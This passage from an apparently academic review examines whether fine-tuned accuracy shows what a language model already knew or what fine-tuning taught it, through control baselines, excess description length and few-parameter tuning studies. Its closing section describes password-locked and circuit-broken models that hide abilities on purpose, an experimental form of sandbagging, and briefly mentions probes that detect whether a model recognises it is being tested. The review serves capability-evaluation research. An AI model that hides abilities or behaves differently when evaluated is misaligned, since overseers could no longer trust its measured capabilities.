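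It's tempting to subtract the untrained network's score, *U*, from the fine-tuned score, *F*, and to treat the rest as pretrained knowledge, *K*. With *b* for known answers that the model lost in fine-tuning, *c* for unknown answers that it gained and *N* for the number of items, the result is

*F* − *U* = *K* + (*c* − *b*)/*N* − *U*.

This equals *K* only if the pretrained model's net gain from fine-tuning equals the untrained network's whole score. There are two reasons to expect these to differ, and they shift the result in opposite directions.

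Training examples can give away answers that the pretrained model already knew, which makes the subtraction remove too much. Suppose that a model knows 600 of 1,000 answers, that cues in the examples give away 400, and that these are spread evenly over known and unknown items. The untrained network scores 40%. The pretrained model gets its 600 answers plus 160 of the others, for a score of 76%. The difference is 36 points, although *K* is 60%. Under these assumptions, the right formula has the same form as the correction for guessing:

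*K* = (*F* − *U*)/(1 − *U*) = 0.36/0.60 = 60%.

But the formula assumes that both networks learn equally well from the examples, and a pretrained model may learn more. Li and colleagues' random tags make a good test because they did not exist when GPT-2 was trained, so we know that *K* is zero, apart from lucky guesses. Yet the formula gives a *K* of 20% for the linear probe, 44% for the small neural network and 72% for the prefix.

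The untrained-model baseline is therefore more informative when it is high. If a network that starts with no knowledge gets 70% of the answers right, it must have learned many of them from the training examples. A score near chance is much weaker evidence, as Zhong and colleagues cautioned about LAMA's hard facts.

### Comparing learning curves

A single score after training doesn't show how quickly a model reached it. In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) compared learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples. They built eight reasoning tasks and tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa on them, first zero-shot where possible, then after training on increasing numbers of examples, usually from 62 to about 4,000. In six of the tasks, they kept the model's representations fixed and trained only its output layers.

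They added controls to each curve. One was a baseline without a pretrained network, which received only GloVe word vectors. Another removed nearly all the language from the question. For example, a question about whether a 24-year-old is older or younger than a 55-year-old became the two numbers with a blank between them, and the possible answers became the nonsense words "blah" and "ya". A model that learns just as well from this version is probably not relying on its knowledge of words like "older".

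The table gives percent accuracies for two large models. One version of BERT learned to fill in whole words during pretraining, while the original sometimes filled in parts of words.

| Task | Model | Zero-shot | Best after training | Best for baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing ages (chance 50) | RoBERTa | 98 | 100 | 79 |
| | BERT, whole-word | 70 | 100 | 79 |
| Comparing object sizes (chance 50) | RoBERTa | 84 | 91 | 74 |
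| | BERT, whole-word | 55 | 81 | 74 |
| "Always", "never" and so on (chance 20) | RoBERTa | 14 | 55 | 56 |
| | BERT, whole-word | 10 | 57 | 56 |

Both models score perfectly on the ages task after training, so those scores don't distinguish them. But RoBERTa was almost perfect before any training on the task. Removing the language reduced RoBERTa's accuracy by 51 points, to chance, while BERT's fell by only 15 points on average over the learning curve. Talmor and colleagues conclude that BERT learned part of the task from the training examples, which seems right.

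RoBERTa's skill was narrower than its score suggests. Its zero-shot accuracy was 76% when the question gave years of birth. When typical ages such as 20 and 35 replaced the years in the same sentence, accuracy fell to 12%, because the model still compared the numbers as ages. The zero-shot score shows that RoBERTa had learned to compare people's ages in a familiar form, but not that it could compare numbers in general.

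The task with "always" and "never" is closer to COPEN, since it asks how often a kind of thing has some property. For example, the model has to complete a sentence about chickens having horns with "never". Zero-shot scores were around or below chance, and training brought even the best model only one point above the GloVe baseline. Talmor and colleagues infer that the models learned the task mostly from the training examples. This is plausible, but similar scores don't prove that the models and the baseline reached them in the same way. GloVe's vectors are also learned from large amounts of text, so the baseline starts with some information about chickens and horns too. The control that removed the language kept those words, so a model could still have used what it knew about them.

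*Life after BERT* (2022) found that none of the later models it tested, up to 2.8 billion parameters, could do the same task zero-shot, and took this as a sign that existing pretraining methods can't teach it. But failure in one format is weak evidence about what a model has learned.

Talmor and colleagues fine-tuned all the model's parameters in two of their eight tasks. One of these asked for a thing with two properties, such as something that is usually at hand and used for writing. The training and test questions had different answers, much as COPEN separates its kinds. RoBERTa reached 87%, compared with 49% for a baseline without a pretrained network. However, removing the language barely affected the learning curves, and the models could not take the test zero-shot because the layer that chose the answer started with random parameters. Talmor and colleagues thought the high scores suggested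 that the models had the necessary knowledge, but they couldn't clearly tell whether the ability existed before fine-tuning. This was the only experiment on knowledge of kinds that the controls failed to resolve, and it was the one most like COPEN's fine-tuning.

### Teaching an invented language

If a model knows none of the answers in advance, its fine-tuned score comes from what fine-tuning taught it. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, created this situation with formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In one language, a symbol becomes "3 1" or "1 2 3", another becomes "6 5" or "6 4 5", and a third becomes "9 8 7" or "8 7". Higher-level rules arrange these pieces in various orders and combine the results into long strings. The strings have no meaning, and the researchers could make as many new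 ones as they needed.

They fine-tuned 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on 1 to 1,024 strings, and tested them on another 1,024 strings from the same language. They also made invalid strings, some only a few edits away from valid ones. A model passes the test if it assigns higher probabilities to valid strings than to invalid ones.

With enough examples, models of every size converged on the best achievable performance. They had not seen the test strings and could not have known the rules beforehand, so they must have learned the rules from the training strings. Here *K* is zero and the fine-tuned score is close to its maximum, so the upper bound is about as loose as it can be, even though the test items were held out.

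When Ghosh and colleagues put the same strings in the prompt without updating the parameters, results varied widely between models, and larger models did better. Fine-tuning removed that advantage. This is mildly reassuring for researchers who compare the fine-tuned scores of small and large models, since it shows that a larger model doesn't always learn more from the same examples. But formal languages are unusual because a model needs no knowledge of the world to learn them. On COPEN, a larger model might learn more from an example because it knows more about the things in it.

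The experiment also doesn't rule out that pretraining helped the models learn. It may have given them a general ability to find patterns, even though they didn't know these particular ones. To measure this effect, a researcher could fine-tune networks with random parameters on the same strings and compare the learning curves.

### From probes to full fine-tuning

The untrained-model baseline is the easiest of these controls to adapt to full fine-tuning. A researcher gives the network random parameters and fine-tunes it on the same examples for as long. A high score is a warning that the pretrained model, too, may have learned the task during fine-tuning. Learning curves can also be adapted, but they require several training runs.

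Random answers are harder to carry over, because each one must be assigned to something that appears in both the training and test items. In Hewitt and Liang's task, this is the word, and in COPEN's random split it could be the entity. When COPEN's training and test items come from separate kinds, a model can memorise little that would help on the test, so the control would stay near chance however much the real examples taught. *Geometrically Disentangling* reports a version of this problem on tasks about word sequences. Its control probe couldn't predict labels for words it had not trained on, and selectivity came out higher than the real probe's score.

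The same limit applies when researchers shuffle the labels between items. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this with a three-way classification and got an average accuracy of 33.2%, almost exactly chance, compared with 69% to 91% for the real labels. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies networks trained on invented formal tasks, probes also stayed at the baseline with shuffled labels. These results are useful checks that test answers have not leaked into training. But shuffling destroys every real pattern in the labels, including those a model could learn from the examples, so a chance score doesn't show that the model learns nothing from the real labels.

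Some recent studies get around this by designing a control for a particular cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's internal state, copied from one point in its written reasoning, would help it reach the right answer directly. Early states helped more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The study shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which kept that cue but removed all others. All 50 probes in its main analysis still beat their controls.

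*Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies a similar idea to knowledge of kinds. It compares probes for categories in WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, with probes for random groups of words of similar length, frequency and capitalisation. It also trains a probe on these surface features alone. One similar control for COPEN would be to fine-tune a model on the true-or-false statements with the name of the kind removed, leaving only "raise their young on milk", for example. Any accuracy above that of always guessing the more common label would have to come from the wording of the properties.

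The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) recommends that studies of probes report control tasks, compare results with probes on random representations, prefer simple classifiers, and test whether the model uses the information a probe finds. It treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes a property. That inference is too strong if the probe can learn a general rule from its examples, because a rule is easier to learn than random answers even for a probe that gets no useful information from the model.

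Controls may also need changes for methods that involve no training on the test's labels. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined measures of whether a model recognises that it is being tested, which are computed from the difference between the model's average internal states on two sets of prompts. A version built to contain no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores, because the test items differed in surface form. Noël needed other controls besides shuffling labels, since the choice of prompts affected the scores more than the choice of model did.

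*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) fine-tunes one model on a teacher model's choices and another on the same choices shuffled between prompts. Both models train on the same prompts in the same order for the same number of updates, so any difference between them should come from how the choices were paired with the prompts. On a knowledge test, such a control could show how much a model gains from learning the answer format and the frequency of each answer. But it could underestimate that gain, because shuffled labels may train a model to ignore what it knows.

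A run with scrambled labels is a fair control only if it otherwise matches the run with correct labels. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), which tests models of brain recordings, found almost identical scores after fine-tuning on correct and scrambled labels, 0.8397 and 0.8392. But the runs with correct labels could last for 20 passes through the data and the others for only 10, and the paper warns that the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) similarly found that a language model fine-tuned on deliberately mislabelled product reviews did about as well on other tasks as one fine-tuned on correct labels. Both versions scored below 50% on film reviews and below 5% on school mathematics, so there was little useful learning that the wrong labels could have disrupted.

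## Telling elicitation from teaching by the information absorbed

Control experiments can show that training examples reveal answers, but they don't measure how much a particular pretrained model learned from those examples. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to measure this directly, on the premise that elicitation should take very little information and teaching should take a lot.

Researchers often make this argument informally. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) starts from the finding that fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples can raise a model's reasoning to the level of o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It infers that the pretrained parameters already contained the ability to reason, and that later training can't bring out an ability the model never acquired in pretraining.

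The inference is reasonable, but 1,000 examples can carry a lot of information, and counting them doesn't show how much. Suppose each example contains a worked solution of 5,000 words, and each word gives the model one bit of information on average because the model can't fully predict it. The examples then carry five million bits, while 1,000 yes-or-no labels carry about 1,000.

### What "already knew it" can mean

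Suppose a model fails a test, trains on one labelled example and then gets nearly everything right. If the test covers unrelated facts, such as the birthplaces of a thousand people, the model must have already known them, because one example about Dante can't supply the others. But if the right answer is always the longest option, one example may be enough for a model that knows nothing about the subject.

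COPEN's similarity task suggests a harder case. Suppose a model knows what kind of thing every entity is, including that Inter Milan and Pohang Steelers are football clubs and that Milan is a city. But it takes "similar" to mean "often mentioned together", so it answers that Milan is more similar to Inter Milan than Pohang Steelers is. Fine-tuning shows it that "similar" means "same kind", and its score rises from 20% to 80%. It is unclear whether the model knew 80% of the answers before fine-tuning.

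If pretrained knowledge is what a model could answer when asked in the best possible way, then the model already had this knowledge before fine-tuning, provided that a better question would have produced the same answers. "Which of these is the same kind of thing?" might have been enough. In that case, fine-tuning only taught the model what the question meant, which COPEN was not meant to test.

But perhaps no wording would have worked, because the model could name each entity's kind but couldn't compare 21 candidates at once. In that case fine-tuning taught it a procedure, and its new answers depend on both that procedure and the facts. The two cases could have the same score before fine-tuning and the same score after it. Someone who only wants to know whether the model had learned the entities' kinds might still say yes in both.

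A post on the forum LessWrong, *thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation*, describes a real model that had to learn what a question meant. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, can tell positive tweets from negative ones when someone asks it to. The author gave it only a vague instruction to evaluate each text, and fine-tuned it on 256 tweets with one of four codes for the answer:

| Code | Positive | Negative |
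|---|---|---|
| Words | "Positive" | "Negative" |
| Usual numbers | "1" | "0" |
| Reversed numbers | "0" | "1" |
| Unrelated words | "Horizontal" | "Vertical" |

The model learned all four codes and could apply them to French tweets without further training. Its ability to judge sentiment clearly predates the fine-tuning. However, it could not have learned from its earlier training that "Horizontal" would mean "positive" in this experiment, so even this clear case of elicitation includes a little teaching.

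The choice of code also affected how far the new behaviour generalised. When the author changed the instruction to ask for the opposite of the evaluation, only models trained with the first two codes ever succeeded, though all the models had learned from the same tweets and the underlying judgment was the same. What fine-tuning brings out can therefore depend on details unrelated to the knowledge being tested.

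### Which answers were within reach

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* defines a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours the model can produce with a limited number of attempts and a limited amount of search. Training that makes these behaviours more frequent is elicitation, and training that adds new behaviours to the set is creation, which corresponds to teaching.

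The paper bases this on an idea from physics, free energy. Let *p*₀(*y*) be the probability that the pretrained model gives response *y* to some prompt, and *q*(*y*) the probability after training. Each response has an energy *E*(*y*), which is low if the training favours it. Training then minimises

average of *E*(*y*) under *q* + *β* × KL(*q*, *p*₀),

where KL measures how far *q* has moved from *p*₀, and *β* sets the penalty for moving. The solution is

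*q*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) × exp(−*E*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, training multiplies each response's original probability by some factor. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, the energy is minus the reward. In fine-tuning on demonstrations, the energy is low for responses that are more common in the demonstrations than in the model's own output.

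This explains how elicitation can cause a large jump in accuracy. Suppose the model already gives the right answer to a question 0.1% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time. The right answer overtakes the wrong one once its advantage in reward exceeds *β* × ln 500, or about 6.2*β*, and the model's usual answer then changes from wrong to right.

It also shows why the boundary is hard to draw. A researcher who samples ten answers from this model has a 1% chance of seeing the right one, compared with 63% for a researcher who samples a thousand. The first researcher would probably conclude that training had created the ability. The paper acknowledges that accessible support depends on the sampling budget and method, and that there is no unique way to estimate it.

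Other behaviours are out of reach because they require a series of steps that are each unlikely, as a long proof may. The model almost never completes the series, however many times it tries. The paper treats this as a barrier that training can overcome with search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps. If the model gives a behaviour zero probability, multiplying that probability by any factor leaves it at zero, so only new information can help. Reinforcement learning, like fine-tuning on demonstrations, can therefore either elicit a behaviour or create one, depending on where its candidate answers come from.

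True-or-false tests such as COPEN's pose a problem for this definition. Any model can answer "true" or "false" to any statement, so it can produce each right answer even before fine-tuning. But it may be unable to label a whole series of statements correctly. A model that guesses has only a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of getting all 100 statements right in a series of that length. To apply the definition to such a test, we need to know how much probability the model gives to the whole series of correct labels, and how quickly that probability changes with training.

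### Counting the bits

Donoway and colleagues measure this with excess description length (EDL). They express loss in bits, as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The loss is one bit when *p* is 1/2, three bits when *p* is 1/8, and about 0.1 bits when *p* is 0.93.

The name comes from a problem in communication. Alice and Bob have identical copies of a pretrained model and the same list of training questions, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. They agree on a code based on the model's predictions, in which the higher the probability the model gives a label, the fewer bits it takes to send. After each label, they both train their copies on it in the same way, so the copies stay identical. If the model is learning, later labels take fewer bits.

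The total length of Alice's message is the description length of the labels. It is the sum of *ℓ*₁, *ℓ*₂ and so on up to *ℓ*ₙ, where *ℓ*ᵢ is the loss on label *i* before the model has trained on it. EDL is

EDL = (*ℓ*₁ + *ℓ*₂ + … + *ℓ*ₙ) − *n* × *L*,

where *L* is the finished model's average loss on held-out items.

The sum counts everything the model failed to predict during training, including noise that no amount of training could make predictable. The second term is the code length of *n* new labels under the finished model, which measures the uncertainty that remains. The difference is the information from the training labels that now helps the model predict new ones. More passes over the same data don't change the first term, because Bob already has the labels, so they affect EDL only through *L*.

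Researchers can calculate EDL from an ordinary training log and a test. An earlier measure, surplus description length, is harder to calculate because it subtracts the loss of the best possible model, which is usually unknown.

In an invented test with 100 yes-or-no training labels, two models both finish with a loss of 0.1 bits per label. Model F's loss is 1 bit on each of five labels and 0.1 bits on each of the other 95. Model S's loss falls steadily from 1 bit to 0.1 bits over the 100 labels.

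| | Model F | Model S |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of the labels | 14.5 bits | 55 bits |
| 100 × final loss | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| EDL | 4.5 bits | 45 bits |

If the two models also end up equally accurate, their fine-tuned scores don't show that Model S absorbed ten times as much information during fine-tuning.

One way to interpret these numbers is to consider an ideal learner that starts with a probability for each possible rule and updates by Bayes' theorem. If the labels follow one of the rules exactly, the number of bits needed to encode them using the learner's predictions shows how much probability it initially gave to rules that fit all of them. A total of 4.5 bits corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 23, and 45 bits to about 1 in 35 trillion. A neural network isn't an ideal learner, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they suggest that a model could "already know"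 how to do a task in the sense that it gave the right rule a relatively high probability before fine-tuning.

This fits the model that misunderstood "similar". A similarity question has 21 options, so a model with no preference among them absorbs 4.4 bits from the answer. If the model only had to choose between two meanings, "often mentioned together" and "same kind", one or two answers could be enough to show which was intended. A model that had to learn how to compare kinds would probably keep giving correct answers a low probability for much longer.

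### When EDL can be negative

Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is at least zero on average if the training and test items are independent draws from the same distribution and training is population-monotonic, meaning that the expected loss on new items never increases. Each training label is new to the model when it is first scored, so its expected loss equals the model's expected loss on new items at that stage. The expected EDL is therefore the sum, over all the labels, of how much higher the model's expected loss on new items was at that stage than at the end of training. Since this loss never increases, no term in the sum can be negative.

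A single run can still give a slightly negative EDL by chance, but a large negative EDL usually means that one of the assumptions has failed.

COPEN violates the first assumption because its training and test items come from separate kinds. A model might learn a lot about football clubs and politicians and still have a higher loss on fungi than on the last few training labels. EDL could then be negative even though the training helped. Holding out some items from the training kinds would avoid this problem, but EDL would then measure what the model learned about those kinds instead of what carried over to the test.

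### Learning in simplified settings

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified settings to show how EDL behaves. In one, each of 100 labels is the result of a coin toss. A sensible model gives both answers a probability of one half, so encoding all the labels takes 100 bits. The model can later memorise these labels, but this won't help it predict new ones, which still take one bit each. EDL is therefore 100 − 100 = 0. If the model becomes overconfident after memorising the labels, new ones will take more than one bit each on average, making EDL negative.

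In another setting, a learner considers eight rules equally likely, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question, so the learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/8. A "yes" label provides three bits of information, and the learner then knows which rule is right and can answer every later question. Averaged over the eight possible rules, the label provides only 0.54 bits, because it is usually "no" and eliminates just one rule. A yes-or-no label can't give such a learner more than one bit on average, but it can improve the learner's answers to any number of future questions.

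This is how Donoway and colleagues explain elicitation after one example. But the argument works equally well for a learner whose eight rules are all crude guesses about wording. The label shows which rule is right, and a rule can give the right answers on a test without requiring any knowledge of the subject.

When a task consists of many separate pieces, teaching can make EDL per example rise before it falls. Suppose a task has 100 concepts, each example covers one at random, and learning a concept saves one bit whenever it comes up again. EDL per example rises at first because each new concept lets the finished model do better on a larger share of the test. It peaks at about 0.3 bits after about 179 examples, then falls as more examples repeat concepts the model has already learned. Total EDL levels off at 100 bits. In elicitation, by contrast, Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example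 to fall from the beginning.

But the rise comes from having to cover many concepts. If a new ability depends on one simple rule, a model could learn it without the rise, and this would look like elicitation. Teaching a model that narrower kinds inherit the properties of broader ones might be an example.

Answer formats complicate the pattern further. If the training answers all begin with "The answer is", a model that gives this phrase low probability has a high loss on it at first, then learns it almost immediately. This can temporarily lower EDL per example while the model is still learning the subject. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that carry the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

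### Experiments with EDL

Donoway and colleagues outline their experimental results alongside the theory. The companion paper *Bits That Count*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, develops these results. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

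As the training set grew, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example often unlocked a large share of its best performance. Teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, and then measured EDL on a target task that used that skill. A task that had shown the teaching pattern before this training showed the elicitation pattern afterward, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers had taught the model the missing skill themselves, they did not have to guess whether it had that skill.

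This supports the idea that relevant knowledge reduces EDL. It is weaker support for inferring relevant knowledge from a low EDL, because other things can reduce EDL too. The researchers also shuffled the labels, and EDL fell to nearly zero, which confirms that EDL doesn't simply measure the amount of training. But like other controls with shuffled labels, this one can't show whether the model learned cues from the real labels.

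LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, leaves the pretrained parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA and similar methods fell behind full fine-tuning once EDL passed a threshold, which was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter in elicitation and more than 1 bit in teaching. With a million trained parameters, the threshold would be between 10,000 and 100,000 bits for elicitation and over a million for teaching.

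These figures may help someone choose a training method, but they are hard to interpret as storage limits. It's unclear why a parameter that can hold one bit of newly taught information would be full at a tenth of a bit or less when the model already has the ability. Donoway and colleagues describe the thresholds as empirical observations and leave their theoretical basis as an open question.

### Training a handful of parameters

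Another approach limits how much fine-tuning can add by limiting how many parameters it may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the conference NeurIPS in 2025, trained randomly chosen parameters and measured how much of the improvement from full fine-tuning remained:

share of gap recovered = (score with few parameters − score before training) / (score after full fine-tuning − score before training).

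Training only 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a model's score before training and its score after full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters grew. This held across several sizes and families of model, including reasoning models.

A hundred tuned parameters can't store the answers to a large test, so if the model answers questions about unrelated facts correctly, most of the information must have been in it already. But a hundred 32-bit parameters could in principle hold 3,200 bits, which is plenty for learning an answer format or which answers are most common. If the pretrained model did badly because it answered in the wrong form, that alone could account for much of the gap between its accuracy and the fine-tuned model's, so closing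 half of the gap doesn't show that tuning elicited half of the knowledge.

The number of parameters needed also depends on the training method. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a version of Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters that had already been trained to follow instructions. Each trained parameter controlled a fixed pattern of changes spread across the network. One method was supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

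| Trained parameters | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 83% | 91% |
| 120 | 84% | 95% |

Thirteen parameters occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits. This is strong evidence that the model could already do most of the mathematics, since nobody could fit instructions for solving word problems from scratch into so little space. But with supervised fine-tuning alone, the same number of parameters would have produced less than half of the improvement.

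Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because written solutions contain many details that don't matter, such as the choice of words, and the model can't separate these from the details that do. In reinforcement learning, the only useful signal is the reward. With four attempts at a problem, each marked right or wrong, that signal is at most four bits per pass through the problem. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it from other differences between the two methods.

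The size of the improvement is less certain. Elsewhere, the same paper lists the untrained model's GSM8K score as 88.2%, a figure taken from earlier work. From that baseline, training 13 parameters would have added about three points instead of 15, and much of the larger gain might come from how the researchers prompted the model or read its answers. Morris and colleagues also mention that Qwen models may have been pretrained on similar problems. The result would still be a case of elicitation, but the model might have been recalling solutions as well as reasoning.

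### A low EDL without prior knowledge

Learning a crude cue can take as little information as learning to use existing knowledge correctly. Suppose that 98.7% of the answers to the invented yes-or-no test are "yes". A model with no knowledge of the subject starts with a loss of one bit per label, learns the imbalance after about five labels, and from then on gives "yes" a probability of 98.7%. Its average loss is then 0.1 bits, and its EDL is about 4.5 bits. Both figures match Model F's, even if Model F already had the knowledge before fine-tuning.

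Few tests are so unbalanced, but cues in the wording can have the same effect on a balanced one. If odd phrasing marks nearly all the false statements, the model needs only enough labels to learn that pattern. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL doesn't reveal how a model makes its predictions, and that an improvement may come from pattern matching or statistical regularities. A low EDL shows that the task was easy for the model to learn. To show that pretraining is the reason, a researcher has to compare the model with something that lacks the pretraining, such as a network trained from scratch on the same labels.

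*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into its definition. The complexity *C* of a task is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on it. The conditional complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score when it can also use the model. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

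information = *C*(without the model) − *C*(with the model).

In principle, comparing the program's length with and without the model solves the problem of crude cues. If "always answer yes" is good enough, the program is short either way, so the difference is close to zero. If the test requires thousands of unrelated facts, the program without the model must store them all, but a program that uses a model that knows them can be much shorter, so the difference is large.

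Nobody can calculate either term, because there is no general way to prove that a program is the shortest. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues can put an upper limit on the second term by finding a short program that works. Some of their programs contain a prompt, others added parameters, and others compressed training examples. The researchers compress the examples using the model, much as Alice compresses her labels, but these programs must also store the questions.

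On GSM8K, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. Raising it another six points, to 78.4%, took a program of 151 kilobytes, roughly 280 times as large. Some of the improvement on a single task may therefore take far less information to elicit than the rest, so it may be wrong to ask whether fine-tuning elicited or taught the ability as a whole.

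The first term is harder to estimate, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't report the difference, but they did adapt networks with random parameters. With the Olmo3 7B architecture, the best random network scored 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained one. On an instruction-following test, the scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. Pretraining therefore seems essential for the mathematics, while adaptation alone was enough to get about a quarter of the instruction test right.

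They also found that after pretrained models were trained further, much shorter programs were enough to reach high scores. They take this to mean that the further training made what the models had learned in pretraining easier to reach. But that training included training data for both tests, so it may have taught the models some of what they needed. The researchers checked for this effect with two other tasks, which are a better guide to how far the finding extends.

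### Why bits do not convert into known answers

EDL depends on the training procedure as well as on the model. Models F and S could even be the same model, trained at two different speeds. With a very low learning rate, each label changes the parameters only slightly, so later labels keep needing many bits to encode for longer. After enough passes through the data, the model may reach the same final loss, but its EDL will be higher. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as a real feature of learning and advise keeping the procedure fixed in comparisons. For a claim about prior knowledge, it would be safer to try several procedures, because a high EDL under one of them may only mean that the procedure was inefficient.

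A model that knows some or all of the answers can also have a high EDL, even when the procedure is good. It may know the subject well and still need many labels to learn an unusual answer code or a complicated format. If it knows half of the answers and learns the other half from the examples, EDL measures the total information it absorbed but doesn't show which answers it already knew.

We also cannot calculate *K*, the share of answers the model knew from pretraining, by combining EDL with the fine-tuned score. EDL is zero both for a model that predicts the labels perfectly from the start and for one that knows nothing and learns nothing. The final loss distinguishes these two cases, but it doesn't distinguish a model that knew the answers from one that found a cue. A model that knew 30% of the answers and one that knew 70% might both need five bits to learn what the test required.

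The measure is most useful when other evidence has already ruled out simple explanations for the accuracy. Suppose a model reaches 70% with an EDL of a few bits, an untrained network stays at chance, and the answers are unrelated facts that no short rule could produce. The model then had little opportunity to learn many answers from fine-tuning, so 70% is probably not far above what it already knew. An equally small EDL would be much weaker evidence on COPEN, where one rule about how properties pass from broader to narrower kinds could supply many of the answers.

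## When fine-tuning shows less than the model knows

The argument that fine-tuned accuracy is an upper bound depends on fine-tuning bringing out what the model knows. This is hard to check in an ordinary model because nobody has an independent record of its knowledge. Some researchers have created such a record by hiding an ability in a model or by writing all of its pretraining text themselves.

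### Abilities hidden behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do well on a task only when the prompt contains a password. They fine-tuned a capable model of about 7 billion parameters on prompts with the password paired with good answers, and similar prompts without it paired with a much weaker model's answers. They then fine-tuned the locked model on correct answers without using the password, as someone who didn't know about it would. The model's score with the password shows how much performance there was to recover.

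On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a full solution carries more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. Training on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, usually even when each area had its own password.

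The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the answers came from Llama 7B, the locked model ended up more accurate than Llama 7B but often far below its own score with the password, however many examples it trained on. Even correct reference answers left a large gap when the task was explaining mistakes in code, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well. The gap almost disappeared when the demonstrations came from the capable model that the researchers had used to build the lock. So a fine-tuned score can be too low even when every training answer is correct, if the answers are written in a way that the model has trouble imitating.

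Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewarded the locked model when its own answers were correct. This often recovered most of the ability, but only if the locked model sometimes got the answer right. When it imitated a model that was very bad at mathematics, it rarely found a correct solution to learn from.

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made the hidden ability harder to recover by using circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal representations on chosen inputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone brought out the ability of both the circuit-broken models and ordinary password-locked ones, but steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it runs, did not. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning brought out the ability of the circuit-broken models. The researchers recommend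 fine-tuning wherever possible and report that combining techniques improves the results.

These experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning can bring out an ability that ordinary prompts miss. But an ability that someone has deliberately hidden may be unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the model to be good at most of the tasks before locking it, so the skill was already complete. The lock only had to make the model choose between two ways of answering, depending on whether it saw the password. The lock also seems to have been easy to disturb, since even fine-tuning on the weak model's answers, which the locked model had already learned to imitate, slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks.

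Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern with small networks that apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Some networks learned the task before they were locked, while others trained with the lock from the beginning. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still only a small number. However, both groups had practised the full task with the password. If a model has never practised an ability, there may be no complete version of it for fine-tuning to restore.

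### Facts a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a case in which fine-tuning brought out almost none of the facts a model had learned. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a GPT-2-style network on these biographies until it predicted the first part of each fact with over 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What major did Anya Briar Forger study?", and tested it on the other half.

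The network learned to answer the training questions almost perfectly but got only 9.7% of the test questions right. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the person's name in the biographies. A network with 682 million parameters, pretrained on the biographies 1,350 times, did no better overall, although the researchers tried many fine-tuning settings.

The way the pretraining text presented the facts made an enormous difference.

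| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, standard order | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

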